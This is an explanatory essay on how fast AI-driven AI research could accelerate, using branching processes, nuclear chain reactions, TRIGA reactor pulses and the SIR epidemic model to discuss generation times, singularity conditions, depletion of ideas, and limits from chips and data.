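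The risk of extinction by chance does not apply to AI progress. At m = 1.1 with Poisson offspring, 82% of family lines die out, because a family with one or two members can easily have no sons. A laboratory's 1% lead is not made up of a few members that could die out by chance. In Burtsev's equation, a lead with R_AI = 1.1 grows. It would therefore be a mistake to give such a programme an 82% chance of fizzling, or to use that figure to calculate how many laboratories would make success nearly certain.

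Luck still affects AI research, since projects fail and companies run out of money, but estimating those risks means studying the projects and companies themselves. The closest match to a dying surname is probably a new idea that only one or two people know. If they drop it before anyone else takes it up, it may disappear even if the field is growing fast.

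## How long one cycle of AI improvement takes

Delayed neutrons made up less than 1% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile, yet they determined how fast the reaction grew. AI can also improve AI by both fast and slow routes, and one generation can take anywhere from a few seconds to a few decades.

AI can improve AI fastest by changing an agent's scaffold, the program around a language model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. An agent can rewrite its scaffold, try the new version on a few tasks and start using it immediately. Training takes longer, both in pretraining, where a model learns from an enormous collection of text, and in post-training, where further practice turns it into a useful assistant or agent. Hardware takes the longest. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives time scales of seconds for scaffolds, months for pretraining and decades for a successor to today's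 most advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips.

| What AI improves | What must finish before the gain helps research | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's scaffold | A rewrite and some test tasks | Seconds to hours |
| Post-training | Experiments, more training of an existing model, testing | Days to months |
| Pretraining | Experiments, a full training run, post-training, testing | Months |
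| Chip design | Design, manufacture, installation in data centres | Years |
| Lithography | Basic research, new machines, new factories | Decades |

A better idea for pretraining is useful only once a working model has been trained with it. Before the final training run, developers run experiments at several scales, generate synthetic training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final run uses less than half of the compute budget for research and development. That run took about three months for a leading model in early 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Companies often announce a model weeks or months after training ends, according to Epoch AI, but their own researchers can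 use it in the meantime.

The time between releases is a poor guide to generation time. *The Release Clock* (Segreto) counted flagship models from seven companies and found that the average gap between releases across the whole group fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 days in 2025. But with 24 releases among seven companies, each company averaged only one every three or four months. Companies also work on several models at once, so a company that releases a model every two months can still spend eight months on each.

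More chips or researchers can't remove all the waiting, because training adjusts a model in many small steps, and each step starts from where the last one ended. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this "serial depth". Extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening any one experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. A more capable model doesn't necessarily shorten the next cycle either. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) lists the rising cost of checking new systems as one thing that could hold back later generations.

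### Growth in steps

The continuous growth equation, dA/dt = cA^p, reaches infinity at a finite date whenever p is above one, even slightly. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved it with A starting at 1 and c equal to 1. A then reaches infinity at time 1 if p is 2, and at time 10 if p is 1.1.

Ord argues that this result depends on treating a series of steps as a smooth flow. In the equation, every tiny gain starts producing further gains at once. In a real loop, a gain has to go all the way round first. If Aₙ is capability after n cycles and f(Aₙ) is the amount that the next cycle adds, then

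Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

Suppose f(A) = A², each cycle lasts six months and A starts at 1. After each of the first five cycles, A is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. After ten cycles, or five years, A has 209 digits. The continuous equation with the same returns reaches infinity after six months, when the stepwise version has only doubled. The stepwise version never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the cycles vary in length, as long as none is shorter than some fixed minimum.

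Doubling times can hide this, because they keep shrinking towards zero while the generation time stays at six months. During the fifth cycle in the example, A grows 1,807-fold in six months, which is equivalent to doubling every 17 days. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from automatically checked attempts at tasks.

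Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, proved a similar result for the standard model of research. They assumed that an improvement makes the remaining problems harder immediately but adds to the AI workforce only after a fixed delay. Over any period shorter than the delay, the size of the workforce depends only on improvements made before the period began. Growth in that period is therefore finite, however high the returns ratio, and the same argument applies to each later period.

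In the numerical example, the software level, A, becomes infinite after about 17 months if there is no delay. With a three-month delay, A never becomes infinite, but its logarithm eventually doubles every 6.4 months. At that pace, a programme whose software had improved a thousandfold would reach a millionfold improvement about six months later.

### The singularity theorem

Reaching infinity by a finite date requires infinitely many cycles before that date, so the cycles have to keep getting shorter. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ the gain from it. Ord's theorem states that A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

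- the cycle times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … have an infinite sum.

Ord calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. If it fails, the cycle times add up to infinity, so only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, and A is still finite then. If the second condition fails, the gains have a finite sum, so A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many cycles. If both conditions hold, all the cycles finish by a certain date, and A exceeds every finite level by then.

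A singularity requires both conditions, however strongly one of them is met. In one of Ord's examples, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has more than 600 digits after four cycles, or 25 months. But the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity. In the other example, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The cycle times add up to about 101 years while the total gain grows without limit, so there is a singularity. One year before it, A has risen by only about 460.

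The process without a singularity is the more alarming of the two. Knowing whether a model has a singularity is little help in predicting how much A grows over any period that people will live through. No finite set of measurements can determine whether there is a singularity, because both conditions depend on what happens after infinitely many cycles.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity such as computing power to become infinite. Even Ray Kurzweil, who is closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, thought it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. Some measures can become infinite without implying anything impossible. For example, if A is the average time an AI works before making a mistake, A becomes infinite when the AI stops making mistakes on the tasks being measured, though it may still be bad at others.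 The theorem is useful in practice because it shows that the forecast depends on generation times continuing to fall and no longer holds once they stop.

### Doublings in two years, one year, six months

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined AI computer scientists who make computing cheaper, which makes more AI computer scientists affordable. Ord gives a simpler version. Suppose computer speeds double every two years, and AI takes over the research that produces the doublings. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast and achieve the next one in a year. The next two take six months and three months, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

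Solomonoff's own figures implied slower improvement. In the 1985 model, the cost of computing halves every four years at first. At the middle of three spending rates, the equations reach infinity after about 11 years. Solomonoff warned that such an infinity usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and instead expected growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

The simpler version clearly shows the effect of a minimum generation time. Suppose no cycle can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to build and install the next computers.

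| Doubling | Length with no minimum | Finished after | Length with a three-month minimum | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2nd | 12 months | 36 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 42 months | 6 months | 42 months |
| 4th | 3 months | 45 months | 3 months | 45 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 46.5 months | 3 months | 48 months |
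| 10th | 34 hours | just under 48 months | 3 months | 63 months |
| 20th | 2 minutes | just under 48 months | 3 months | 93 months |

The two versions are identical for almost four years. After that, the version with a minimum doubles every three months, so growth is exponential again, but at 16-fold a year instead of the original 1.4-fold. Growth is exponential because each cycle multiplies speed by the same factor. If each cycle added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear. If the factor kept rising, growth would keep accelerating but never reach infinity.

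Ord finds the exponential case plausible and describes an intelligence explosion in four phases. First, progress is exponential at the rate that human researchers can sustain. Second, AI takes over more of the work, so the generation time falls and the growth rate rises. This is the only phase that resembles the run-up to a singularity. Third, the generation time stops falling, and growth continues at a much faster exponential rate. Fourth, capability levels off as it approaches some limit.

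Ord points out that AI would still introduce many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion if it simply made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the growth curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the old pace, and governments and safety researchers would have one year to respond to changes that would otherwise have taken ten.

### A speed limit from the delay

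Burtsev calculates how much a delay slows a loop that is above its threshold. When R_AI, the reproduction number of a small lead, is above one and improvements return to research after a delay τ, the lead's growth rate is always below

ln(R_AI)/τ,

and approaches this value as research gets faster. Even if everything else happened instantly, a lead would have to wait τ for each return, and each return could multiply it by R_AI at most.

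If R_AI is 1.5 and the delay is half a year, the value Burtsev uses in the main scenarios, a lead can grow at a rate of at most 0.405/0.5, or about 0.81 per year. At that rate it doubles in about ten months. Faster research helps less as the growth rate approaches this limit. If the growing difficulty of research erodes a lead at a rate of 1 per year, the lead's net growth rate is 0.29 per year. Making research ten times as fast raises that to 0.68, and another factor of ten raises it only to 0.80. Halving the delay to three months would double the limit.

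This limit applies to a small lead, measured against what would have happened without that lead. Total capability can grow faster, for instance if a company is also buying more chips.

### Whether retraining blocks an explosion

Forethought concludes that needing a new training run for every generation slows the acceleration of AI progress but does not prevent it. In its central estimate, fully automated research without retraining has to double software efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the training run must also take half as long. Developers can halve the training time by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model with half as much computation. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

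Retraining matters more when acceleration would otherwise be extreme. If one software doubling would otherwise double the pace of progress, the need to retrain would raise the requirement to two doublings.

Forethought also built a spreadsheet model, which shows a larger effect. It starts with an AI that has just automated AI research after 100 days of training. Half the computing power is then used to search for better algorithms, and the other half to retrain the AI continually. Under one set of assumptions, software reaches infinity in about 5 months if improvements apply immediately and in 16 months with retraining. If the initial training run took only 30 days, the time with retraining falls to 10 months. The 20% estimate assumes that developers have been shortening their training runs as research sped up, while in the spreadsheet research speeds up suddenly, after a training run whose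 length was set when research was slower.

Both calculations allow training to become as short as necessary, and Ord's theorem rules out their infinities if training has any minimum length. How soon that minimum would matter depends on how long it is. If training time halves with every six doublings of software efficiency, a run would shrink from thirteen weeks to one only after software had become several million times as efficient, so a one-week minimum would leave room for an enormous acceleration. A two-month minimum would start to limit the acceleration after an improvement of only about elevenfold. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers can't spread training across enough chips.

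### Loops that skip retraining

Some improvements need no new training run. Developers can write better prompts, give an agent better tools, or store a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on less hardware. These fast cycles resemble prompt neutrons in a chain reaction, while slower cycles that require retraining resemble delayed neutrons.

Suppose R_AI is 1.5, with fast loops supplying 0.4 almost immediately and retraining supplying the other 1.1 after half a year. The fast loops alone are subcritical, so each gain from a new model leads to a burst of quick improvements that dies away after bringing the total to 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, times the original gain. Progress still has to wait for the next model, but the shortest possible doubling time for a lead falls from ten months to about seven. If the fast loops supplied more than 1 by themselves, retraining time would stop limiting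 growth, which would be the equivalent of prompt criticality. The theorem from Li and colleagues doesn't exclude this, because it doesn't cover a model with an extra feedback path that has no delay.

Forethought suggests that gains in running efficiency and post-training could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because they change only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research. For example, an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold may find some useful changes, but the model inside the scaffold stays the same.

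Ord's argument is stronger for scaffolds than for post-training, which does change the model. It also implies that scaffold changes differ from prompt neutrons, which can cause fissions just as delayed ones can, in a reactor with enough uranium for a very long chain of prompt fissions. A scaffold offers far fewer useful changes, so its loop's multiplication factor could start above one, fall below one within days, and rise again when a new model makes different changes worthwhile.

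## Running out of susceptible people and of easy ideas

An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold eventually runs out of changes worth making. Epidemics slow down similarly, because each infection leaves the virus one fewer person to infect. In a simple epidemiological model of this, a supercritical process always brings itself to an end.

### The SIR model

The SIR model divides a population into susceptible people, who can catch the disease, infected people, who can pass it on, and recovered people, who are permanently immune. It is a special case of a theory that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. In *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025) consider this theory the highlight of their field.

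Let s be the susceptible share of the population and i the infected share. If the unit of time is the average length of an infection, then

ds/dt = −R0 × s × i

di/dt = R0 × s × i − i.

R0 is the number of people that one infected person would infect if everyone else were susceptible. Later in the epidemic, an infected person still has R0 contacts that could pass on the disease, but only a share s of them are with susceptible people. The reproduction number at time t is therefore

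Rt = R0 × s.

If R0 is 2 and a quarter of the population has already caught the disease, Rt is 1.5. The number of infected people rises while Rt is above one and peaks when Rt reaches one, which happens when the susceptible share s falls to 1/R0. By then, 1 − 1/R0 of the population has caught the disease, a share epidemiologists call the herd immunity threshold.

The epidemic continues past the threshold. At R0 = 2, half the population has caught the disease by the peak, and 15% of the population is infected then. Those people infect slightly less than one other person each on average, and the people they infect pass it to fewer still. Another 30% of the population, called the overshoot, catches the disease before the epidemic ends.

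The total share infected, z, follows from a short argument. If z of the population catches the disease and each of them has R0 contacts, the average person has R0 × z contacts with infected people over the whole epidemic. When contacts are random, the chance of having none is e^(−R0 z). The people who have none are exactly those who escape, so

1 − z = e^(−R0 z).

| R0 | Share who have caught it by the peak | Share infected at the peak | Share who catch it in total | Rt at the end |
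|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.5% | 31% | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 6% | 58% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 80% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 67% | 30% | 94% | 0.18 |

This is the same equation as the one for the survival of a family line with Poisson offspring, with z in place of the survival probability and R0 in place of m. So if all infections last equally long, the chance that one infected person starts a major outbreak equals the fraction of the population that a major outbreak infects. At R0 = 1.5, both are 58% (Britton 2018, *Basic stochastic transmission models and their inference*).

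The two numbers differ when some people stay infectious for much longer than others. In a common version of the model, infected people recover at a constant rate, and the chance of a major outbreak is only 1 − 1/R0, or 33% at R0 = 1.5, but a major outbreak still infects 58% of the population. Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023) explain in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* that the share infected depends only on the average number of people each person infects, as long as everyone is equally susceptible. The chance of a major outbreak also depends on how unevenly those infections are distributed.

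### A check against Manaus

Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* (2023) that the overshoot never exceeds 29.8% of the population, a maximum it reaches at an R0 of about 2.15. At a higher R0, most people have already caught the disease by the peak, so fewer are left to catch it afterwards.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the model with the first wave of COVID-19 in Manaus, Brazil, which spread with few restrictions. With the city's R0 of about 2.3, the model predicts an overshoot of 29%. Antibody data suggest that 36% of the city had caught the virus by the time Rt first fell to one, and that another 30% caught it by mid-August.

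The predicted overshoot was close to the actual one only because the model overestimated both the share of the city infected by the peak and the final share by about 20 points. At R0 = 2.3, infections should have peaked after 57% of the city had caught the virus, and the wave should have reached 86%. The actual figures were 36% and 66%. Rt in Manaus fell to one well before the loss of susceptible people alone would have brought it there, perhaps because people became more careful or because those with the most contacts caught the virus first. The number of susceptible people did fall, but a forecast that relied on that alone would have put the peak too late.

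### Research productivity

Researchers who take up promising ideas leave fewer for others, so one would expect each researcher to achieve less over time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in every industry, product and group of firms they examined. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. By the time of their study, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the average researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much to each doubling.

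This history says less about the threshold than it may seem to. Suppose chip density doubled every two years for 45 years, or about 22 times. An 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four doublings. By the conventional method, the returns ratio r, the number of doublings of output per doubling of research effort, was therefore around five. If denser chips could have done the research themselves, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting much harder to find. (The estimate gives researchers credit for everything, including gains that came from bigger factories, so it is probably too high.)

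Economists also dispute what has become harder. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending had increased. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster labour productivity growth, and that relationship stayed fairly steady. The growth that remained after accounting for patents declined.

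Patents are an uncertain measure of ideas, because a firm can split one invention into several patents or patent smaller inventions than it used to. But Fort and colleagues may be right that firms still find ideas as easily as before. The strength of the AI loop depends on how much research it takes to make a model a given percentage better. The loop could still weaken at a laboratory that produces more ideas than ever if each idea has a smaller effect.

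### Picking apples

Most growth models describe the state of research with one number, such as software efficiency. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) use two, because they think AI agents and people exhaust different parts of the supply of ideas. They compare research to picking apples from a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while an AI agent picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches.

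If h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, the share still on the tree is

h × e^(−u−w) + (1 − h) × e^(−u),

where u is the amount of searching that people have done and w is the amount that agents have done, each adjusted for how fast they find apples. The first term is the apples that both can reach, and the second is those that only people can reach.

Suppose a training program has a thousand possible improvements, and people have already found 500, spread evenly from easy to hard. A new agent can find only the easiest 40%, where 200 improvements remain. It finds them within days and then stalls, with 300 harder ones left. Running the agent for another month or running ten copies finds nothing more. A later agent that can reach the easiest 70% finds another 150 and then stalls too.

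A laboratory would do best to use the agent first and switch back to people before the agent has found every idea it can. If the agent finds ideas ten times as fast as people for the same money, the laboratory should switch once the agent has found five sixths of the ideas within its reach. People then continue at their old pace, finding the same percentage of the remaining ideas each month. The agent gives the laboratory a one-time gain without changing its growth rate. In the standard growth models, by contrast, better AI speeds up research for as long as it remains in use.

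People would have found some of the agent's discoveries later anyway, so its contribution overlaps with theirs. Epidemics have a similar overlap. According to a formula from Roberts and colleagues, stopping one infected person from passing on a disease prevents an average of 4.7 infections when R0 = 1.2. When R0 = 2, it prevents an average of only 0.7, because most of the people protected catch the disease from someone else.

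### Evidence for the stall

Cunningham and Shetty support the model with several cases in which agents improved on good human work. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on a program that trains a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not ground-breaking research.

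The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible, allows a rough comparison between AI and human contributions. Between May 2024 and early 2026, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. Muon, a new optimiser invented by people, reduced training time by 21% in one step. The two AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe in detail reduced it by about 1.2% and 0.9%, using standard tricks such as replacing a slow loop with a faster library call. The comparison favours people somewhat, since Muon arrived when the program still had more room for improvement.

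Cunningham and Shetty estimate how much human work an agent could replace on such problems before stalling, but they give about a week in one passage and about a month in another. They also define a low apple as one that an agent can pick, so it is easy to explain any stall afterwards by saying the remaining apples were too high. A proper test would be to run the same agent again on a problem it has already worked on and see whether it makes further progress.

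The model also predicts jumps when new agents appear, but Cunningham and Shetty don't expect to see them in overall progress. Companies release models often and keep updating the software around them, AI also helps people work faster, and human discoveries give agents new things to try. Since both smooth growth and jumps in overall progress are compatible with the model, individual problems are the best place to look for evidence for or against it.

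Open problems in mathematics are useful for this because people keep lists of them. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Later in 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom (a mathematician, not the economist above) had chosen the problems for their interest and difficulty. With $300 per problem, the best system solved 3% and the others solved none.

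*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that AI systems and people using them solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models. Someone relying only on the evidence above might have expected such results to take years. A stall is evidence of what one model can do with one budget, and the next model may be able to do much more.

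Proving theorems does little to build a better AI, so these successes are weak evidence about AI improving AI. Optimisation problems are closer to AI research. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which Cunningham co-wrote, looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries from about January 2026. By August, discoveries of security flaws had accelerated sharply and results in mathematics somewhat, but optimisation results had not accelerated dramatically. The apple-picking model would predict this if agents were finding many small improvements and few large ones. Companies may have made larger improvements without publishing them.

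### When the tree feeds the picker

In AI research, the ideas one agent finds make the next agent more capable. Cunningham and Shetty extend their model to include this, and find that progress sustains itself without further human work if there are enough ideas just beyond the agent's current ability.

Suppose each extra centimetre of reach exposes three new apples, and each apple makes the next agent half a centimetre taller. One centimetre leads to another 1.5, so each gain is larger than the last. Higher up, where a centimetre exposes only one apple, it leads to half a centimetre and the gains shrink. The multiplication factor therefore depends on the agent's current height, and an agent can stop growing at a sparse stretch of the tree even if the branches above it are full. People can restart the growth by picking enough high apples to lift the agent past the gap.

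Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept and don't estimate the density of apples for any real field, but they suggest it varies between kinds of AI research. Better prompts and scaffolds take little compute to test, so agents can find many of them by trial and error. Finding out whether a pretraining change will work at full scale takes much more compute, so a larger share of improvements there may need human insight.

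### Burtsev's finite frontier

Burtsev models depletion as a research paradigm approaching its limit. Capability x is 0 today and 1 at the limit of the current paradigm. Without help from AI, research productivity falls as (1 − x)², to a quarter of today's level at x = 0.5 and 4% at x = 0.8. The hardening rate σ is then 2/(1 − x), which rises without bound as x approaches 1.

The other side of the loop gets stronger. The share χ of AI's potential gain that reaches the next model rises from a half today to nearly one. Combining the two gives

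R_AI = a × χ × (1 − x)/2,

where the gain a measures how much a more capable AI could raise research productivity. R_AI climbs at first as χ improves, peaks at about x = 0.2, and then falls towards zero whatever the value of a.

The table shows Burtsev's results for four values of a and for a programme with no AI feedback. AGI and ASI are at x = 0.5 and x = 0.8, as before. The second and third columns follow from the formula for R_AI.

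| Gain a | Highest R_AI | Capability at which R_AI falls below one | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never above one | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | never above one | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 0.67 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 0.87 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

At a gain of 3, the loop is barely supercritical, and only from about x = 0.11 to 0.30, well short of AGI. R_AI is below one all the way from AGI to ASI, yet that stretch takes 12 years instead of 72, because research keeps the speedup it has already gained from AI even when the loop is subcritical. Ignoring the half-year delay, AI makes research about 3.6 times as fast by the AGI mark and nine times as fast by the ASI mark.

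At a gain of 15, the programme passes the AGI and ASI marks less than half a year apart, during a single supercritical episode. The limit on capability is the same as in the other rows. A government could be right that the current approach will run into diminishing returns and still have only months to act between AGI and ASI.

Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, and notes that no direct measurements yet establish the gain, the growth of χ or the shape of the limit. At gains of 6 and 15, R_AI starts at 1.5 and 3.75, so AI research in those two rows is assumed to be self-amplifying from the start, in 2026. The baseline is probably too fast. Burtsev set it so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback, in line with surveys of experts, but the experts were presumably forecasting a world in which AI does help with research. The differences between the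 rows are therefore more informative than the dates.

### Where ideas differ from susceptible people

In the SIR model, every susceptible person is equally easy to infect, so Rt falls only because susceptible people become rarer. When half of them are left, Rt is half of R0. Researchers tend to try the easiest ideas first, so the remaining ideas become harder as well as rarer, and all of them may be too hard for an agent even when half are left. Depletion can therefore weaken a research loop much sooner than the share of ideas remaining would suggest.

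New susceptible people arrive in a real population through births. Britton describes a version of the model with births and deaths, in which a disease can persist and the susceptible share settles at 1/R0. Rt is then one, and annual infections depend mostly on the birth rate. Doubling the birth rate doubles annual infections, while raising R0 from 2 to 10 increases them by only 80%. A field of research that depended on a steady outside supply of new openings would behave similarly. Better AI would use up each opening sooner, but progress would soon be limited by how often new ones appeared.

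Research also opens up new ideas, whereas an infection never produces a new susceptible person. In the NanoGPT speedrun, one contestant cut training time by 8% by borrowing a way of connecting layers from image-processing networks, and later records built on that change. If discoveries open up new ideas of similar value as fast as researchers use up the old ones, the supply never runs down. The historical fall in research productivity suggests that new ideas usually don't keep up, but it is an average over decades and could hide bursts in particular fields.

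A new paradigm can bring such a burst. In Burtsev's model at a gain of 3, R_AI has fallen to about 0.75 by the time the programme reaches AGI. If a new architecture then moved the limit from 1 to 1.5, R_AI would immediately double to about 1.5 and a second supercritical episode would begin. This resembles a new variant of a virus that infects people who had recovered from the old one. Researchers who saw the loop weaken could not tell from that alone whether another episode was coming, or whether AI itself would find the new paradigm.

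Depletion guarantees that an episode within one paradigm will end, but it may not end early. An epidemic with an R0 of 2 infects about 80% of a well-mixed population, or 400 people in a village of 500 and 40 million in a country of 50 million. Health officials can count the population before the first case, but nobody can count the AI improvements left to find, so even an exact measurement of the loop's strength wouldn't be enough to predict the size of the eventual gain.

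## Heat, fuel and compute as limits on a growing reaction

An epidemic ends because too few people are left to infect. A nuclear chain reaction can also run short of fuel, but one that grows fast usually stops with almost all its uranium unused. Either its own heat lowers the multiplication factor, k, or the energy it releases blows the material apart.

A reactor takes years to use up its fuel. The TRIGA, a small research reactor, needs about 2 kg of uranium-235 to become critical. According to *TRIGA Reactor Characteristics*, a training module from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a typical TRIGA consumes about 20 grams a year, and its operators add a fuel element roughly every second year to make up for the loss.

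### The TRIGA pulse

Operators can also push a TRIGA past prompt critical on purpose, so that the chain reaction grows even without the delayed neutrons. They start with the reactor exactly critical at about 100 watts. Compressed air then shoots a control rod out of the core in about a tenth of a second.

In a pulse from January 2003, removing the rod raised k by $1.99, nearly twice the delayed neutron fraction, to about 1.014. Power reached 523 megawatts, about 2,000 times the steady output of a typical small TRIGA. It stayed above half that level for only 22 milliseconds, then fell without anyone adjusting the controls. The pulse released about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of heat and consumed less than 0.2 milligrams of uranium.

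The pulse ended because the fuel got hot. TRIGA fuel mixes uranium with zirconium hydride, whose hydrogen acts as a moderator. In hot fuel the hydrogen atoms vibrate more strongly and pass some of their energy to the neutrons. Faster neutrons travel further before an atom absorbs them, so more of them leave the fuel without splitting anything. Hot uranium-238 also captures more neutrons. Together these effects lower k by about 0.0001 for each degree Celsius the fuel warms, and they act almost instantly because the moderator is inside the fuel.

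Physicists describe the pulse with the Fuchs–Nordheim model, which ignores delayed neutrons and assumes that no heat escapes while the pulse lasts. Let Δ be the amount by which k starts out above prompt critical, α the fall in k per degree, θ the temperature rise so far, ℓ the prompt generation time, C the heat capacity of the fuel and P the power. Then

dP/dt = P(Δ − αθ)/ℓ

dθ/dt = P/C.

Power rises as long as αθ is less than Δ. It peaks at θ = Δ/α, when heating has exactly cancelled the excess. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating from a negligible starting power gives

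P = (C/ℓ)(Δθ − αθ²/2),

which returns to zero at θ = 2Δ/α. The total temperature rise is therefore twice the rise at the peak. In the 2003 pulse Δ was about 0.007, so the average fuel temperature should have risen by 70°C at the peak and 140°C by the end. (The highest measured temperature was 259°C, since the centre of the core heats up more than the rest.)

The temperature overshoots because the reactor produces heat fastest when its prompt neutrons are only just replacing themselves. Epidemics overshoot for the same reason, and mild epidemics overshoot by almost the same factor.

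In this model, the total temperature rise does not depend on the generation time ℓ. Halving ℓ doubles the peak power and halves the length of the pulse, but the fuel ends up just as hot.

By the end of the pulse, k has fallen as far below prompt critical as it started above it. If operators added less than $2 of reactivity, k is still slightly above one, and the reactor settles at a steady power. A larger addition leaves the reactor subcritical. As Ravnik explains in *Reactor Physics of Pulsing* (2026), it would return to power once the fuel cooled, so operators insert the control rods about five seconds after the pulse.

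Heat protects a reactor only if the fuel can survive it. *Maximum Reactivity Insertion*, a safety analysis on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, calculates that the largest push that would not heat any TRIGA fuel above 1,100°C is $1.90 of reactivity in the worst case, on deliberately cautious assumptions. The IAEA reports that standard TRIGA fuel has withstood many pulses of $4. Other fuels have withstood less. In tests in Idaho, a push of about $2.40 damaged fuel plates made of aluminium and uranium, and one of $3.60 violently destroyed the core.

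In a nuclear explosion, the material flies apart, neutrons escape and k falls permanently below one. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed a city even though less than 1 kg of its roughly 64 kg of uranium underwent fission, leaving over 98% of the fuel unused. Likewise, the fact that AI progress would stop far short of what is physically possible is weak evidence about how much it would change first.

### Chips, electricity and data as shared supplies

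AI research uses up easy ideas much as a reactor uses up uranium, but chips can be reused from one experiment to the next. However, a growing AI workforce has to share them. If research labour grows tenfold while the number of chips available for experiments stays fixed, each researcher gets a tenth as much computing for experiments. Because the AI researchers run on chips too, a laboratory has to divide its stock between the researchers and their experiments. A data centre's electricity supply also limits how many chips can run at once.

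A fixed stock of chips limits growth more like heat in a TRIGA reactor than like fuel use, because growth itself makes further growth harder and the effect wears off if the supply expands. But a shortage of chips would not produce the TRIGA's overshoot and collapse, in which heat builds up in the fuel and drives the power back down to almost nothing. A laboratory would keep its discoveries and continue making new ones as fast as its chips allowed.

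Data limits progress less evenly across fields. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on current trends, the internet will not supply enough new data after 2028 for AI to keep improving at today's pace. Developers can partly avoid this shortage by training models on their own attempts at tasks that a computer can check. This works well for mathematics and code. It also suits much of AI research, because an agent can try a change and see whether training gets faster. In biology, however, feedback is often slow, noisy or expensive.

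A data shortage might therefore slow AI's progress in other fields more than it slows the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms but doesn't improve as much at most economically valuable work.

### Ten times the labour on the same chips

Suppose a laboratory has a hundred researchers and enough chips for a hundred experiments a month, and AI then raises its research labour tenfold. If each idea takes one experiment to test, the laboratory still tests a hundred ideas a month and the extra labour adds nothing. In that case labour and compute are perfect complements. But if the researchers use their extra time to pick the hundred best ideas out of a thousand, the same chips yield more discoveries, and labour has partly substituted for compute.

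Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, the elasticity is the percentage by which a firm raises the amount of compute it uses per worker. An elasticity above one makes the two inputs substitutes, and one below one makes them complements. In the standard formula, with compute fixed and both inputs given equal weight, raising labour by a factor L multiplies the speed of research by

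(½ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ is 1 minus the reciprocal of the elasticity. At an elasticity of exactly one, the formula becomes the square root of L.

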